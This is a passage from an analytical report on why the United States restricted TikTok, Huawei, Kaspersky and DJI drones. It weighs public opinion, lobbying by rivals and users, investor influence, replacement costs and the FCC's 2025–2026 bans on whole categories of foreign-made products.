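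Krishnamoorthi said the calls "transformed a lot of lean yeses into hell yeses". The claim that TikTok's campaign backfired has persisted, but it comes mostly from the bill's supporters, and even Krishnamoorthi was describing members who were already inclined to vote yes. The Star's *US House vote on TikTok ban suggests broader prism*, a South China Morning Post report, found signs that the calls had also helped TikTok, as opposition to the bill grew in the days before the vote. It concluded that for most members, constituents' views were either one factor among several or hardly counted. Of those who voted no, 33 cited free speech, 20 complained that the bill was rushed and at least 26 wanted a general privacy law instead.

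The classified briefing the day before the House vote on TikTok seems to have changed few minds. Representative Sara Jacobs said that nothing she heard there was unique to TikTok (Freking 2024, *House overwhelmingly votes to ban TikTok if its Chinese owner doesn’t sell*).

The Senate was less eager than the House, and the bill could have died there. House leaders attached it to aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which most senators wanted to pass. The House approved the new version by 360 to 58 on 20 April (Dennis and Barinka, 2024, *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track*). Michael McCaul, the bill's author, was still calling the app "a spy balloon in Americans' phones" fourteen months after the Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on 24 April.

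### Public support for a ban

If public alarm had driven the law, support for a ban should have risen before the vote. It fell. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) gives the results of four surveys of American adults:

| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
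| March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Pew collected the March 2023 answers in the days around the TikTok hearing, according to CBS News' *Study*, so the 50% figure may partly reflect coverage of the hearing. Support had already dropped to 38% by the time the House voted, Pew Research Center reported that month.

The share of adults using TikTok was 33% in both 2023 and 2024, so a growing audience doesn't explain the drop in support for a ban up to 2024. Support fell even among non-users, from 60% to 42%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (2024). More of the lost support went to "not sure" than to opposition, which looks more like fading interest than successful advertising by TikTok. The share of adults who saw the app as a national security threat also fell, from 59% in 2023 to 49% in early 2025, according to The Hill's *Support for TikTok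 ban plunged over past 2 years*.

Kuran and Sunstein allow for cascades limited to a small group, and Congress might be such a group. Members who knew little about TikTok may have followed colleagues who claimed to have seen alarming intelligence. Either a cascade or a persuasive case would produce a 50–0 vote. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, saw more classified information than most members and voted no, calling TikTok "largely a potential threat".

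### What 170 million users changed

Both sides of the TikTok debate based their main argument on the app's popularity. Senator Mark Warner described its 170 million American users as vulnerable to propaganda, while opponents of the bill talked about the small businesses that depended on those users. The app had about 50 million American users when Trump first tried to ban it in 2020, so each year of delay made the potential harm larger and a ban harder to carry out.

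The size of TikTok's audience shaped the law. White House officials told lawmakers they wanted a sale rather than a ban, partly because Americans liked the app. The Senate had the deadline for a sale extended from six months to nine, with a possible 90 more days, which moved it past the November election. "Nothing will happen before the election," Senator Richard Blumenthal told The Dispatch. That summer, Pew found that 61% of TikTok users opposed a ban and 10% supported one, and that half of all adults thought a ban was unlikely.

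TikTok briefly went dark in the United States in January 2025. Cloudflare's *TikTok ban takes hold* (2025) uses the internet company's traffic data to show a sharp fall in TikTok traffic and a rush to alternatives, led by RedNote, which is also Chinese. Trump promised an extension before he took office. The unenforced ban remained in place until 22 January 2026, according to *Efforts to ban TikTok in the United States*. Wang and Lee (2026), in *The Exception That Persists*, call the law the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the American market.

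India's ban shows that a government can ban a technology that has a huge audience. Such an audience gives the government more to lose from a ban, but India's government was willing to accept that during a deadly border dispute.

### Restrictions without headlines

Congress's deadline determined when DJI was listed, and no scandal or accident forced the listing. Mysterious drones over New Jersey filled the news a year earlier, while lawmakers were finishing the defence bill that set the deadline. But in September 2024, two months before the first sightings, the House had already passed a bill to put DJI on the list.

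| Event | What officials had already started | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Election interference, public by January 2017 | No known move to ban Kaspersky | Removal order eight months later |
| Balloon, February 2023 | TikTok hearing announced; vote on a bill planned | No law that year |
| Gaza content, from October 2023 | Bill in preparation for seven months | Law six and a half months later |
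| None for DJI, December 2025 | Deadline set a year earlier | Listing on schedule |

Public attention was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a restriction. The balloon received far more coverage than DJI's listing but led to no law. Attention does seem to speed up restrictions. The war in Gaza helped a bill that might otherwise have waited, and federal agencies began blocking DeepSeek's chatbot within days of it unsettling stock markets in January 2025, though only on official devices.

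Popularity's effect on the form of a restriction is hard to isolate. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, but the deadline was negotiated for months and the law was not enforced. DJI was listed by an agency, and the listing took effect immediately. Popularity explains much of the trouble with enforcement. But restricting TikTok also required an act of Congress because the courts had blocked Trump's 2020 order, and a less famous video app would have needed one for the same reason.

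Attention from a few persistent legislators may matter more than public attention. Representative Elise Stefanik pursued DJI for years, and Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi's group kept working on TikTok after most of Washington had lost interest. Persistence isn't always enough, though. Hospitals still buy Contec's monitors despite Senator Rick Scott's campaign against Chinese medical devices.

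## Lobbying by rivals, users and investors

Like the legislators who kept pursuing DJI and TikTok, some companies, users and investors had a lasting interest in the outcome. Some companies stood to gain customers from a ban, some users stood to lose from one, and some investors owned a large share of the company under threat.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake tends to beat a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a ban would bring one rival $50 million and cost a million users $100 each. The users would lose twice as much as the rival gained, but the rival can sensibly spend several million dollars on lobbying, while no user has more than $100 to protect. Users who do nothing also keep the product if other people defeat the ban, so most leave the lobbying to others. Olson thought large groups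 could overcome this if people already belonged to an organisation for another reason, such as training or insurance, and it could also lobby. Among rivals, he expected the biggest to pay most of the lobbying costs because it gains the most.

Rivals that lobby for a ban may succeed less often than their strong interest in one suggests, because the target is also a single company with a great deal to lose, and so is a large investor in it.

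Lobbying can start a restriction that officials weren't considering, or it can speed up, delay, soften or widen one they already wanted. Showing that rivals started a ban requires evidence that they acted before officials did. Showing that lobbying changed a ban is easier, because researchers can compare what officials first proposed with what they ended up doing.

### Campaigns by rivals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid for the best-documented campaign against any of the five products. In March 2022 the Washington Post published emails from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Meta had hired to turn the public against TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok*. The firm used dozens of local public relations companies to place opinion pieces and letters to the editor, especially in key congressional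 districts. One director wrote that TikTok was "the real threat" while Meta was "the current punching bag". Staff shared a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" and pushed local stories about dangerous teenage crazes, including two first rumoured on Facebook. The first, a challenge to slap a teacher, never existed on TikTok. The second, a challenge to vandalise school property, led Senator Richard Blumenthal to call for TikTok executives to testify.

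The Associated Press' *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022) reports that Meta confirmed hiring the firm and said every platform should face scrutiny in line with its growing success.

The emails prove that Meta paid to make TikTok unpopular, but they are weak evidence that it got TikTok restricted. Trump had already tried to ban the app in 2020, and Congress acted in 2024, after a year in which public support for a ban fell. The emails the Post quoted were about children and data sharing, and none contained a request for a forced sale. Trump opposed the 2024 law on the grounds that it would benefit Facebook, which Meta owns.

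American drone makers lobbied more openly. In September 2023 their trade association, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), launched a coalition with more than 20 companies, including the drone makers Skydio and BRINC. A DJI representative had once sat on AUVSI's board. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Launches Partnership for Drone Competitiveness* lists what the coalition wanted: tax credits, loan guarantees, grants for emergency services, limits on government purchases, and time for agencies to replace foreign drones. AUVSI's Michael Robbins later asked Congress for a package modelled on its computer chip subsidies (Robbins (2024)).

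DroneXL (2026) says it obtained documents showing that AUVSI privately backed an immediate ban in Utah while publicly supporting a gradual transition. The site is hostile to the association, but it also reports that a police drone group accused AUVSI of "overt gaslighting" over drone legislation.

Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told the House committee on China in June 2024 that it would be "completely insane" to depend on geopolitical adversaries for drones (Bry (2024), in *Statement of Adam Bry*). Some drone pilots blamed him for the proposed ban. He replied in Skydio's *Testifying for the China Select Committee and Policy Restrictions on Chinese Drones* that the company did talk to policymakers about the risks of Chinese drones, but that the government had acted against those drones before Skydio had a product. He is right about the order, since the Army told its units to stop using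 DJI drones in 2017 and Skydio's first drone went on sale in 2018. Skydio therefore didn't start the restrictions, but it may have influenced the harsher ones that followed, because it was already spending more than half a million dollars a year on lobbying in 2022, according to PetaPixel's *Skydio CEO Denies Lobbying to Get DJI Drones Banned in the US* (2024).

The December 2025 listing also went further than the coalition had publicly requested. It blocked new drones from allied countries, although the coalition spoke for manufacturers in those countries as well as American ones. The coalition may have helped put drones on the agenda, but the White House's wish for domestic production better explains why the listing was so broad.

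There is less evidence on Huawei, and it is older. In October 2012, days after the House intelligence committee published its warning, the Washington Post reported that staff in three congressional offices said American technology firms had lobbied them for more scrutiny of Huawei. The Post also described a Cisco marketing document about Huawei, but Cisco's general counsel denied that the company had used it for lobbying. He said Cisco had only answered a committee request with public information about an old patent and copyright dispute (Chandler (2012), in *Cisco submitted the following Letter to the Editor of the Washington Post*). One unnamed staffer said competitors could "gin up lawmakers who are already wound up about China", as quoted in TechRadar's *Cisco, US tech firms reportedly urged Congress to investigate Huawei, ZTE*. By that account, the rivals were encouraging a suspicion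 that lawmakers already had.

### Carriers, police and farmers

Huawei's American customers were companies, so they were easier to organise than a million households. The Rural Wireless Association represented 55 small carriers, each with fewer than 100,000 subscribers, according to CSIS's *With U.S. Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, Where Will Rural America Turn?*. When the FCC proposed in 2018 to ban the use of its subsidies to buy equipment like Huawei's, the association wrote that the rule would "irreparably damage" rural broadband, Telecompetitor reported. It estimated that the rule would affect at least a quarter of its members (Fierce Network's *Huawei equipment currently deployed by 25% of U.S. rural wireless carriers*). Bigger trade groups also objected, including CTIA, the wireless industry's main association, according to RCR Wireless News' *Industry associations push back on FCC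 move to ban Chinese equipment vendors*.

The FCC adopted the rule anyway in November 2019. When the agency formally named Huawei and ZTE as threats in mid-2020, the association said it was "stunned" and asked for a delay (Inside Towers, *RWA "Stunned," Asks FCC to Delay USF Cutoff for Huawei, ZTE Gear*, 2020). By December the FCC had ordered carriers to remove the equipment.

The carriers did get help paying for removal, through a federal reimbursement programme. They are still arguing over its terms. In June 2026 the FCC asked for comments on letters from two carriers, Pine Belt and Viaero, in *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Requests for Clarification* (2026). Pine Belt had been warning about the cost of replacement since 2018.

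DJI's users had more success. Police and fire departments already belonged to professional associations, the condition under which Olson expected a large group to be able to lobby. In June 2024 three of these associations, representing more than 6,000 public safety drone programmes, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee to oppose the Countering CCP Drones Act, Representative Elise Stefanik's bill to put DJI on the Covered List (DroneXL (2024)). The House added the bill to its version of the annual defence act that month. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Senate committee's drafters left it out of theirs, and farm groups were also warning that an immediate ban would be disastrous.

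Hobbyists and small businesses had no such associations. The Drone Advocacy Alliance, a coalition that included drone shops, gave them templates for contacting their legislators. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet critical of the campaign, reported that the alliance tried to recruit farmers, business owners and people concerned with public safety.

FLYING's *Senators Urged to Adopt Anti-China Drone Measure* links the Senate's decision to the public safety agencies' objections. That is plausible, though the drafters may have had doubts of their own. The final law gave the government a year to audit DJI before the automatic listing took effect, so if the users' lobbying worked, it delayed the ban by about a year.

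TikTok had far more users, but it had to organise them itself. It sent phone notifications that led users to flood congressional offices with calls, and it brought video creators and small business owners to the Capitol to describe what they would lose, Fortune (2024) reported. The House still passed the bill by a wide margin.

### Spending on lobbyists

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their income or spending every quarter, along with the subjects they worked on. The totals cover all subjects combined, so Meta's total can't be treated as spending against TikTok. The totals also exclude donations to candidates and most public relations work, including campaigns like Targeted Victory's.

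| Company | Position | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Target | $2.58 million in 2020, $4.94 million in 2022, $8.74 million in 2023, $10.36 million in 2024, $8.3 million in 2025 |
| Meta | Rival of TikTok | Over $20 million in 2021, $24.4 million in 2024 |
| DJI | Target | Over $1.5 million in 2023; $17.4 million from 2016 to September 2025 |
| Skydio | Rival of DJI | $560,000 in 2023 |
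| BRINC | Rival of DJI | $240,000 in 2023 |

ByteDance's figures come from The Daily Dot and, for 2025, Issue One, a group that campaigns to limit money in politics. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025) gives Meta's 2024 total. The drone companies' 2023 figures come from Videomaker's *Skydio CEO denies Skydio lobbied for DJI drone ban* and The Droning Company. Legis1, which sells data on Congress, tallied DJI's long-run total.

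DJI spent nearly twice as much on lobbying in 2023 as Skydio and BRINC combined, and ByteDance quadrupled its spending in four years, but both lost in Congress. Companies hire more lobbyists when they are in trouble, so these losses don't show that lobbying is useless. ByteDance's spending fell sharply in early 2026 (Issue One), around the time the TikTok sale went through.

A company that officials suspect of serving a hostile state may also get less from the money it spends on lobbying. The Washington Times (2012) reported that in July 2012 Representative Frank Wolf sent his colleagues a letter to read before they agreed to meet lobbyists for Huawei or ZTE. Sheriffs who fly DJI drones don't face that suspicion, which may be why DJI's customers seem to have lobbied more effectively than DJI did.

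### Jeff Yass and the president

The American investor Jeff Yass co-founded the trading firm Susquehanna International Group, which bought about 15% of ByteDance early on. His own share of ByteDance was worth about $15 billion in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024), which also found that he was the biggest donor of that election cycle, having given $46.4 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), he had given $61 million since 2010 to the Club for Growth, a conservative group that opposed banning TikTok.

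Trump met Yass at a Club for Growth retreat in Florida on 1 March 2024 and came out against the TikTok bill the next week. Kim and Ibssa (2024), in *Trump's TikTok ban reversal comes after meeting megadonor*, wrote that nobody yet knew what the two men had discussed. Yass said his libertarian principles led him to oppose a ban, and the Club had hired Trump's former aide Kellyanne Conway to help defend the app. According to Popular Information's *The secret to changing Trump's mind*, the New York Post reported that Yass was telling Republican members he would stop funding anyone who supported the bill, which his spokesperson denied.

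If Yass did try to change votes in the House, he failed, since even close Trump allies such as Jim Jordan and Stefanik voted yes. But enforcement depended on the president alone, and Trump repeatedly put off the ban after returning to office in January 2025. By August Yass had made his first donations to a Trump political group, including one of $15 million, the largest he had given to any committee (Sludge (2025)).

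The sequence of events is suspicious, and investor influence is a reasonable explanation. But Trump also resented Facebook, which he called an "Enemy of the People" when he announced his new position on TikTok, and he wanted the votes of young people who liked the app. Any of these three motives could explain his behaviour, so the dates don't show which of them influenced him.

Trump's family also has money in DJI's rivals. Donald Trump Jr. joined the advisory board of the drone maker Unusual Machines in November 2024, ABC News reported, and The Intercept (2025) reported that watchdogs worried he could profit from his father's spending on American drones. That is a conflict of interest, but it can't explain how the DJI ban began, because the House had passed Stefanik's bill two months before he joined the board.

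### Did members of Congress vote for their shares?

A week after the House passed the TikTok bill, Quartz reported that 44 of the 352 members who voted yes owned shares in competing technology companies such as Meta, Google and Snap. Their combined holdings were worth between $29 million and $126 million. The figures come from Quiver Quantitative, a company that tracks congressional investments, and leave out members who file their disclosures by hand.

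Of the 352 members who voted for the bill, 44 (12.5%) owned such shares. That percentage can't show whether owners were more likely to support the bill without the same figure for the 65 members who voted no. If eight of those 65 owned such shares, the rate would be 12.3%, and ownership would have made no visible difference. If 20 did, owners would have been more likely than other members to oppose the bill.

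The published counts allow a comparison only for Meta. Using Quiver's data, *Congress Moves To Ban TikTok* (Katje, 2024) found that 16 House members owned Meta shares, of whom 15 voted yes and one didn't vote.

| | Voted yes | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 352 | 65 |
| Reported shares in competing companies | 44 (12.5%) | Not published |
| Reported shares in Meta | 15 (4.3%) | 0 |

All 15 voting members who owned Meta shares supported the bill, but this is weak evidence of a link between owning the shares and voting yes. Of all the members who voted, 84% voted yes, so even if owning Meta shares had no effect, there would be about a one in thirteen chance of all 15 doing so.

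Even a real link between owning technology shares and voting for the bill might have another cause. *Ban TikTok?* (Axelrod, 2024) notes that many of the bill's opponents were free speech absolutists or came from the edges of their parties, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the same side. Members like these may own fewer technology shares for reasons unrelated to TikTok. The shareholders also didn't decide the result. If all 44 had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 308 to 109, more than the two-thirds it needed under the House's fast-track procedure.

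People made the same mistake about Huawei. SiliconANGLE (2012) relayed a Chinese report that 73 of the 535 members of Congress had a stake in Cisco. Cisco was a common investment, and the number doesn't show whether members who held its stock treated Huawei differently from those who didn't.

### Kaspersky

The Kaspersky ban is the hardest to explain as the work of rivals. Kaspersky's large American competitors had an obvious motive to seek a ban, but none is publicly known to have campaigned for one.

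Reporters found companies exploiting existing official suspicion of Kaspersky in their marketing. Within days of the September 2017 order to remove Kaspersky from federal computers, a sales representative at the Canadian reseller Softchoice was emailing clients about it. So was a marketing company working for the American firm Malwarebytes, whose chief executive apologised. The Romanian company Bitdefender ran an advertisement with a Trojan horse and defended it as normal competition (BuzzFeed News' *Kaspersky’s Competitors Are Using The US’s Ban As A Selling Point*). The American antivirus maker McAfee based a promotion on reports that the FBI was advising people to remove Kaspersky, and the security writer Graham Cluley called the promotion tacky (Cluley, in *McAfee joins the anti-Kaspersky witch hunt*).

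Lobbying against Kaspersky may have taken place in private conversations with officials that went unreported, but another explanation for the ban is well documented. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab sues over second federal ban* (2018) reports that the White House was reluctant to impose more sanctions on Russia, and that its cybersecurity chief, Rob Joyce, pointed to Kaspersky as evidence that the administration took Russia seriously.

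Kaspersky had tried to win support in Washington. It opened an office near the Pentagon in 2014 with ten American employees (The Moscow Times (2017)), and it paid Michael Flynn, later Trump's first national security adviser, to speak at a 2015 conference (Kaspersky Lab (2017)). In July 2017 the company offered to answer the Department of Homeland Security's questions. According to Kaspersky's account in court, the department replied in August that it would be in touch shortly, then issued its order in September without first hearing from the company.

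Nobody else opposed the Kaspersky ban strongly. Home users could switch to another antivirus program cheaply, so hardly anyone had a reason to write to Congress, and there was no group comparable to the police drone associations or the rural carriers. Private customers still kept the software for seven years after the government had to give it up, which suggests that organised opposition is not the main thing holding up bans. The missing legal power and the Commerce Department's slow investigation explain the delay better than lobbying does.

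## Economic competition and the cost of replacement

Economic interests can work for or against a ban, because a ban helps domestic producers but hurts anyone who depends on the product, especially if no friendly country makes a good substitute. Kaspersky's home users could switch cheaply, but rural phone companies had Huawei and ZTE equipment on their towers, and removing it cost about $5 billion.

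| Product | Position before the main restriction | Main substitutes | Estimated cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment | Over a quarter of world sales; in the US, mainly small rural carriers | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung | $4.98 billion, including ZTE's equipment |
| Kaspersky antivirus | About 1 million American customers | Microsoft Defender (free with Windows), Norton, McAfee | Almost nothing per home user |
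| TikTok | 170 million American users | Instagram, YouTube | No equipment to replace; TikTok claimed $1.3 billion in lost income in the first month |
| DJI drones | Chinese makers, mainly DJI, had about 90% of American consumer sales and 70% of industrial sales | Skydio and BRINC for public agencies | About $200 million for Florida's public agencies alone |

These cost figures measure different things, so they support only a rough ranking. The drone shares are estimates from AUVSI, the drone makers' association, which wanted Congress to be concerned about them. In 2023 Florida barred its agencies from using Chinese drones. State officials valued the grounded aircraft at about $200 million, and the legislature offered $25 million towards replacements. TikTok's estimate of the cost to small businesses and video creators comes from its own court filing. Kaspersky's customers found replacement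 easiest. In September 2024 the company moved them to a program called UltraAV, which installed itself on many computers without asking users' permission.

American substitutes for DJI drones existed mainly for public agencies and companies. Skydio stopped selling to consumers in 2023, which left hobbyists without a comparable American drone.

### The bill for removing Huawei

In 2020, carriers told the FCC that removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress set aside $1.9 billion. But carriers then applied for more than $5 billion, and the FCC settled on an estimate of $4.98 billion, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* (2024). That left the programme $3.08 billion short, so the FCC could reimburse carriers for only part of their costs. Two wireless companies sued the government for more than $430 million,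 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money* (2025).

Congress let the FCC borrow the missing money from the Treasury. The FCC (2026) announced that it took the loan in March 2025 and repaid it in September 2026, partly with money from a sale of radio spectrum. By then the removal order was almost six years old. Carriers had finished only 13 of the 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). In May the FCC had given 26 companies more time because of supply problems and slow permits.

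The estimate averages about $40 million per project, for equipment from two companies that the largest American carriers had mostly avoided. Removing a supplier with a large American market share would cost far more.

### Was the Huawei ban protectionism?

Huawei's case doesn't fit the simplest economic theory of bans, that a government bans a foreign product to give its customers to domestic companies. By 2018 no American company sold full radio networks, the base stations and related equipment that connect phones. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola had sold most of its network business to a Nokia joint venture in 2011. The natural substitutes came from Ericsson in Sweden and Nokia in Finland, so American taxpayers were largely paying carriers to buy from foreign companies. Cisco, an American company, did compete with Huawei in routers and switches, so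 it stood to gain from a ban.

ZTE gained too, although it was Chinese and under many of the same restrictions. Its share of world telecom equipment sales rose from about 8% in 2018 to about 11% in 2021, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. The sanctions on Huawei explain only part of that rise. An American export ban had shut down most of ZTE's business for weeks in 2018, so it started from a low point, and it later won a lot of work on China's own 5G networks. Even so, a policy meant to win customers for American companies would hardly have left a second Chinese supplier better off.

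American officials did care about economic competition with China in a broader sense than protecting a domestic company. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr, worried about who would control 5G, suggested that the United States and its allies could buy a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson. Other officials quickly dismissed the idea.

Kaspersky and TikTok had strong American competitors, but their cases don't support a simple protectionist explanation either. Kaspersky could keep selling to private customers for seven years after the government stopped using its software. Congress passed a law that would have sent TikTok's audience to Meta and Google if ByteDance refused to sell the app, but the president then declined to enforce it.

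### What predicted opposition to Chinese takeovers

Four or five products are too few to separate economic motives from security ones. There is better evidence on the related question of why American politicians object when Chinese companies try to buy American ones. In *The Political Economy of Inward FDI*, Tingley, Xu and colleagues (2015) collected data on 569 of these attempted takeovers between 1999 and 2014. They searched congressional records, agency press releases and local newspapers for objections by officials and found them for about one deal in ten.

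The law lets the government block a foreign takeover only on national security grounds. The researchers suspected that politicians used those grounds to express other grievances, so they tested three predictors:

- Security sensitivity: whether the target had government contracts, worked in infrastructure such as telecoms or banking, or made technology under export controls.
- Economic distress: how far unemployment in the target's industry exceeded the national rate.
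- Reciprocity: how often American companies had completed their own takeovers in the same industry in China.

They then used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each factor changed the chance of an objection with the other factors held at their averages.

| Change | Effect on the chance of an objection |
|---|---|
| Target is security-sensitive | Up almost 6 percentage points |
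| Industry unemployment goes from about 1 point below the national rate to 2 points above | Up from 8% to 14% |
| Share of American deals completed in China rises from 50% to 80% | Down 6 points |
| Target is worth more than $200 million | Up almost 10 points |

Economic distress and reciprocity therefore mattered about as much as security, and both remained statistically significant in every version of the main model. But security lost its significance once the researchers controlled for the year of the deal, the target's size and whether the buyer was state-owned.

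That doesn't mean security was a pretext. The measure of sensitivity counted small mining companies and regional banks along with firms that handled classified information, and a measure that crude tends to make a real effect look smaller. Chinese companies also don't bid for the most sensitive targets. Tingley and colleagues point out that nobody in China would try to buy the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, so the data leave out the deals that would cause the most alarm.

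The study also measured complaints, which often led to no government action. In 2013, for example, a Chinese company bought the pork producer Smithfield Foods for $7.1 billion despite objections in Congress. Economic grievances probably make politicians more likely to raise a security concern, but something else may decide whether the government acts on it.

Reciprocity might help explain the hardest comparison among the products, between TikTok and Temu. China blocks Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but Walmart runs hundreds of stores there. Members of Congress could therefore see banning TikTok as equal treatment, while there was no such obvious argument against Temu. Ordinary voters seem to care about reciprocity too. Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017), in *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, ran survey experiments in the United States and China and found that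 people were more hostile to takeovers from countries that restricted their own companies. But TikTok and Temu differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm that reciprocity explains their different treatment.

### From named companies to whole categories

Before December 2025, every entry on the FCC's Covered List named a company with ties to China or Russia, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FCC then began listing whole categories of products based on where they were made.

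| Date | Category | Exemptions by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and critical components, including motors, batteries and cameras | Until 2028, drones the Pentagon has vetted or that have enough American content; toy drones |
| 23 March 2026 | Consumer routers | Approved models from companies including Netgear, eero and Nokia |
| 28 July 2026 | Advanced mobile robots, such as humanoids | Devices with individual approval |
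| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters with remote connections | Inverters that don't feed the public grid, have enough American content or qualify for a manufacturing tax credit |

The maker's nationality doesn't matter for these categories. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the router rule counts a product as foreign if any major stage of production, including design, happens abroad. The rule therefore covers American brands. In *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (2026), Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that almost nobody makes consumer routers in the United States, apart from some Starlink models that SpaceX says it builds in Texas.

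A company can ask the Pentagon, or for most categories the Department of Homeland Security, for a "conditional approval". It must describe its owners, components and software and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (October 2026). Netgear and Adtran got approvals for routers on 14 April, three weeks after the listing. Some eero models, Calix and Nokia followed within about a month. All the companies except Nokia are based in the United States, and all make a significant share of their equipment in North America (Spivey, *Conditional Waivers to U.S. Foreign Router Ban Begin Trickling in*, 2026).

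The FCC can also make exceptions for older products. In October 2026 it gave Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

These listings happened much faster than the earlier ones. The FCC spent more than a year consulting the public on its rules for Huawei and ZTE equipment, and as a result treated the camera maker Hikvision less harshly than Huawei. It acted on the router finding in three days without consultation. Wallsten concedes that the law may give the FCC little choice about a listing, but argues that it could still have taken time to decide how to apply one.

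### Industrial policy or supply-chain security

The government argues that foreign technology creates cyber risks, such as a foreign company switching off inverters or spying through a robot's cameras, and that depending on foreign suppliers is dangerous in itself. In its July finding on inverters, it cited "the lack of a secure U.S. supply chain" (FCC, 2026). In its December finding on drones, it objected that relying on foreign models undermined the American drone industry, according to the FCC's summary (2025).

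The worry about supply is reasonable. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio after the company sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. No software test would have found that weakness. The weakness also explains why the government might care where an American company makes its products.

Wallsten calls the approvals process "industrial policy masquerading as a national security framework", arguing that officials are using security law to get factories. He notes that officials cited Volt Typhoon's attacks in the case against foreign routers, although the group had mostly hijacked outdated American models. Making them in the United States wouldn't have kept them updated. He also asks why the government may still buy foreign routers if they are so dangerous. That point is weaker, because the FCC's rules have long exempted devices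 made for federal use, and agencies have their own purchasing restrictions.

The two readings overlap. Lawyers at Holland & Knight call the result "security-driven industrial policy" (Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*). Both recommend building more factories in the United States, so the demand for a production plan can't show which one is right. Better evidence would come from cases where they recommend different things:

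- An allied company with secure software and no Chinese parts, but no plans for an American factory. Supply-chain security would favour approving it, at least while American factories can't meet demand. Industrial policy would not.
- A company with suspected Chinese ties that builds in the United States. TP-Link is the obvious example. Spivey thinks its American investment gives it as strong a case for approval as many other foreign brands, but an approval would be hard to reconcile with the government's fears about who controls it.
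- A product that no American company could make profitably. Industrial policy gives little reason to restrict it, while supply-chain security might.

Consumer routers come close to the last case, because profit margins are too low to make American production attractive. This is some evidence against a purely industrial motive, unless officials misjudged the economics. Nokia's approval doesn't settle the first case, because Nokia already makes equipment in North America.

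The August revision of the inverter listing contains evidence of both security and economic motives. The Pentagon dropped inverters that can't connect to the public grid, because a fault in one would have only local effects. It also added inverters with wired connections, because a hacker could misuse those just as easily. Officials who cared only about protecting domestic factories would have had no reason to make either change. But the revision also exempted inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit, which doesn't make them harder to hack. Hendel (2026), in *Trump admin bans foreign-made robots, power gear amid fears of Chinese influence*, suggests another motive, the administration's hostility to clean energy. That is less likely to be the main motive, since the Pentagon narrowed the ban within a month.

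The evidence so far suggests that officials have real security concerns but that the outcome depends heavily on domestic production. Chinese law can explain why Chinese drones are listed, but not why the same rule covers drones from France or Japan, or why approval depends on moving a factory.

### What rivals and buyers change

American competition did not predict which of the older products faced the heaviest restrictions. Huawei had the weakest American competition in its main business, yet it is the only one in this group whose equipment the government ordered private companies to remove. Competition better predicts how broad a restriction is, mainly since December 2025, when the administration began to treat domestic production as a security goal in itself.

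Dependence mostly affects what happens to products that people already own. The government required removal only where a few carriers had the equipment, and even then it eventually had to provide about $5 billion. Kaspersky's software was cheap to replace, and the Commerce Department could cut off its updates with little protest. Owners of DJI drones, foreign routers and inverters may keep them, and shops may keep selling the approved models. Officials likewise limited new Chinese port cranes but left existing ones in use with extra security measures.

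A block on new models is politically easy because it costs current owners nothing at first. That is probably why the FCC could list foreign routers when almost no American ones existed. The costs come later, as products wear out. CCIA (2026) estimates that this year's listings will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts further rules it has proposed. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon, which owns the router maker eero, and Google, which also sells routers, so it has an interest in a high figure.

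The government also avoided a safety problem that Wallsten had raised. The router listing would have stopped manufacturers from updating approved models, leaving homes with the kind of outdated router that Volt Typhoon had used. The FCC first allowed updates until March 2027, and by May 2026 Spivey was reporting that they could continue through 2028.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and TikTok shows that dependence on a technology can hinder a ban after it becomes law as well as before. People can install another video app in a minute, but they can't take their audience with them. Congress passed the law anyway, and users' attachment to the app became one of the reasons not to enforce it.

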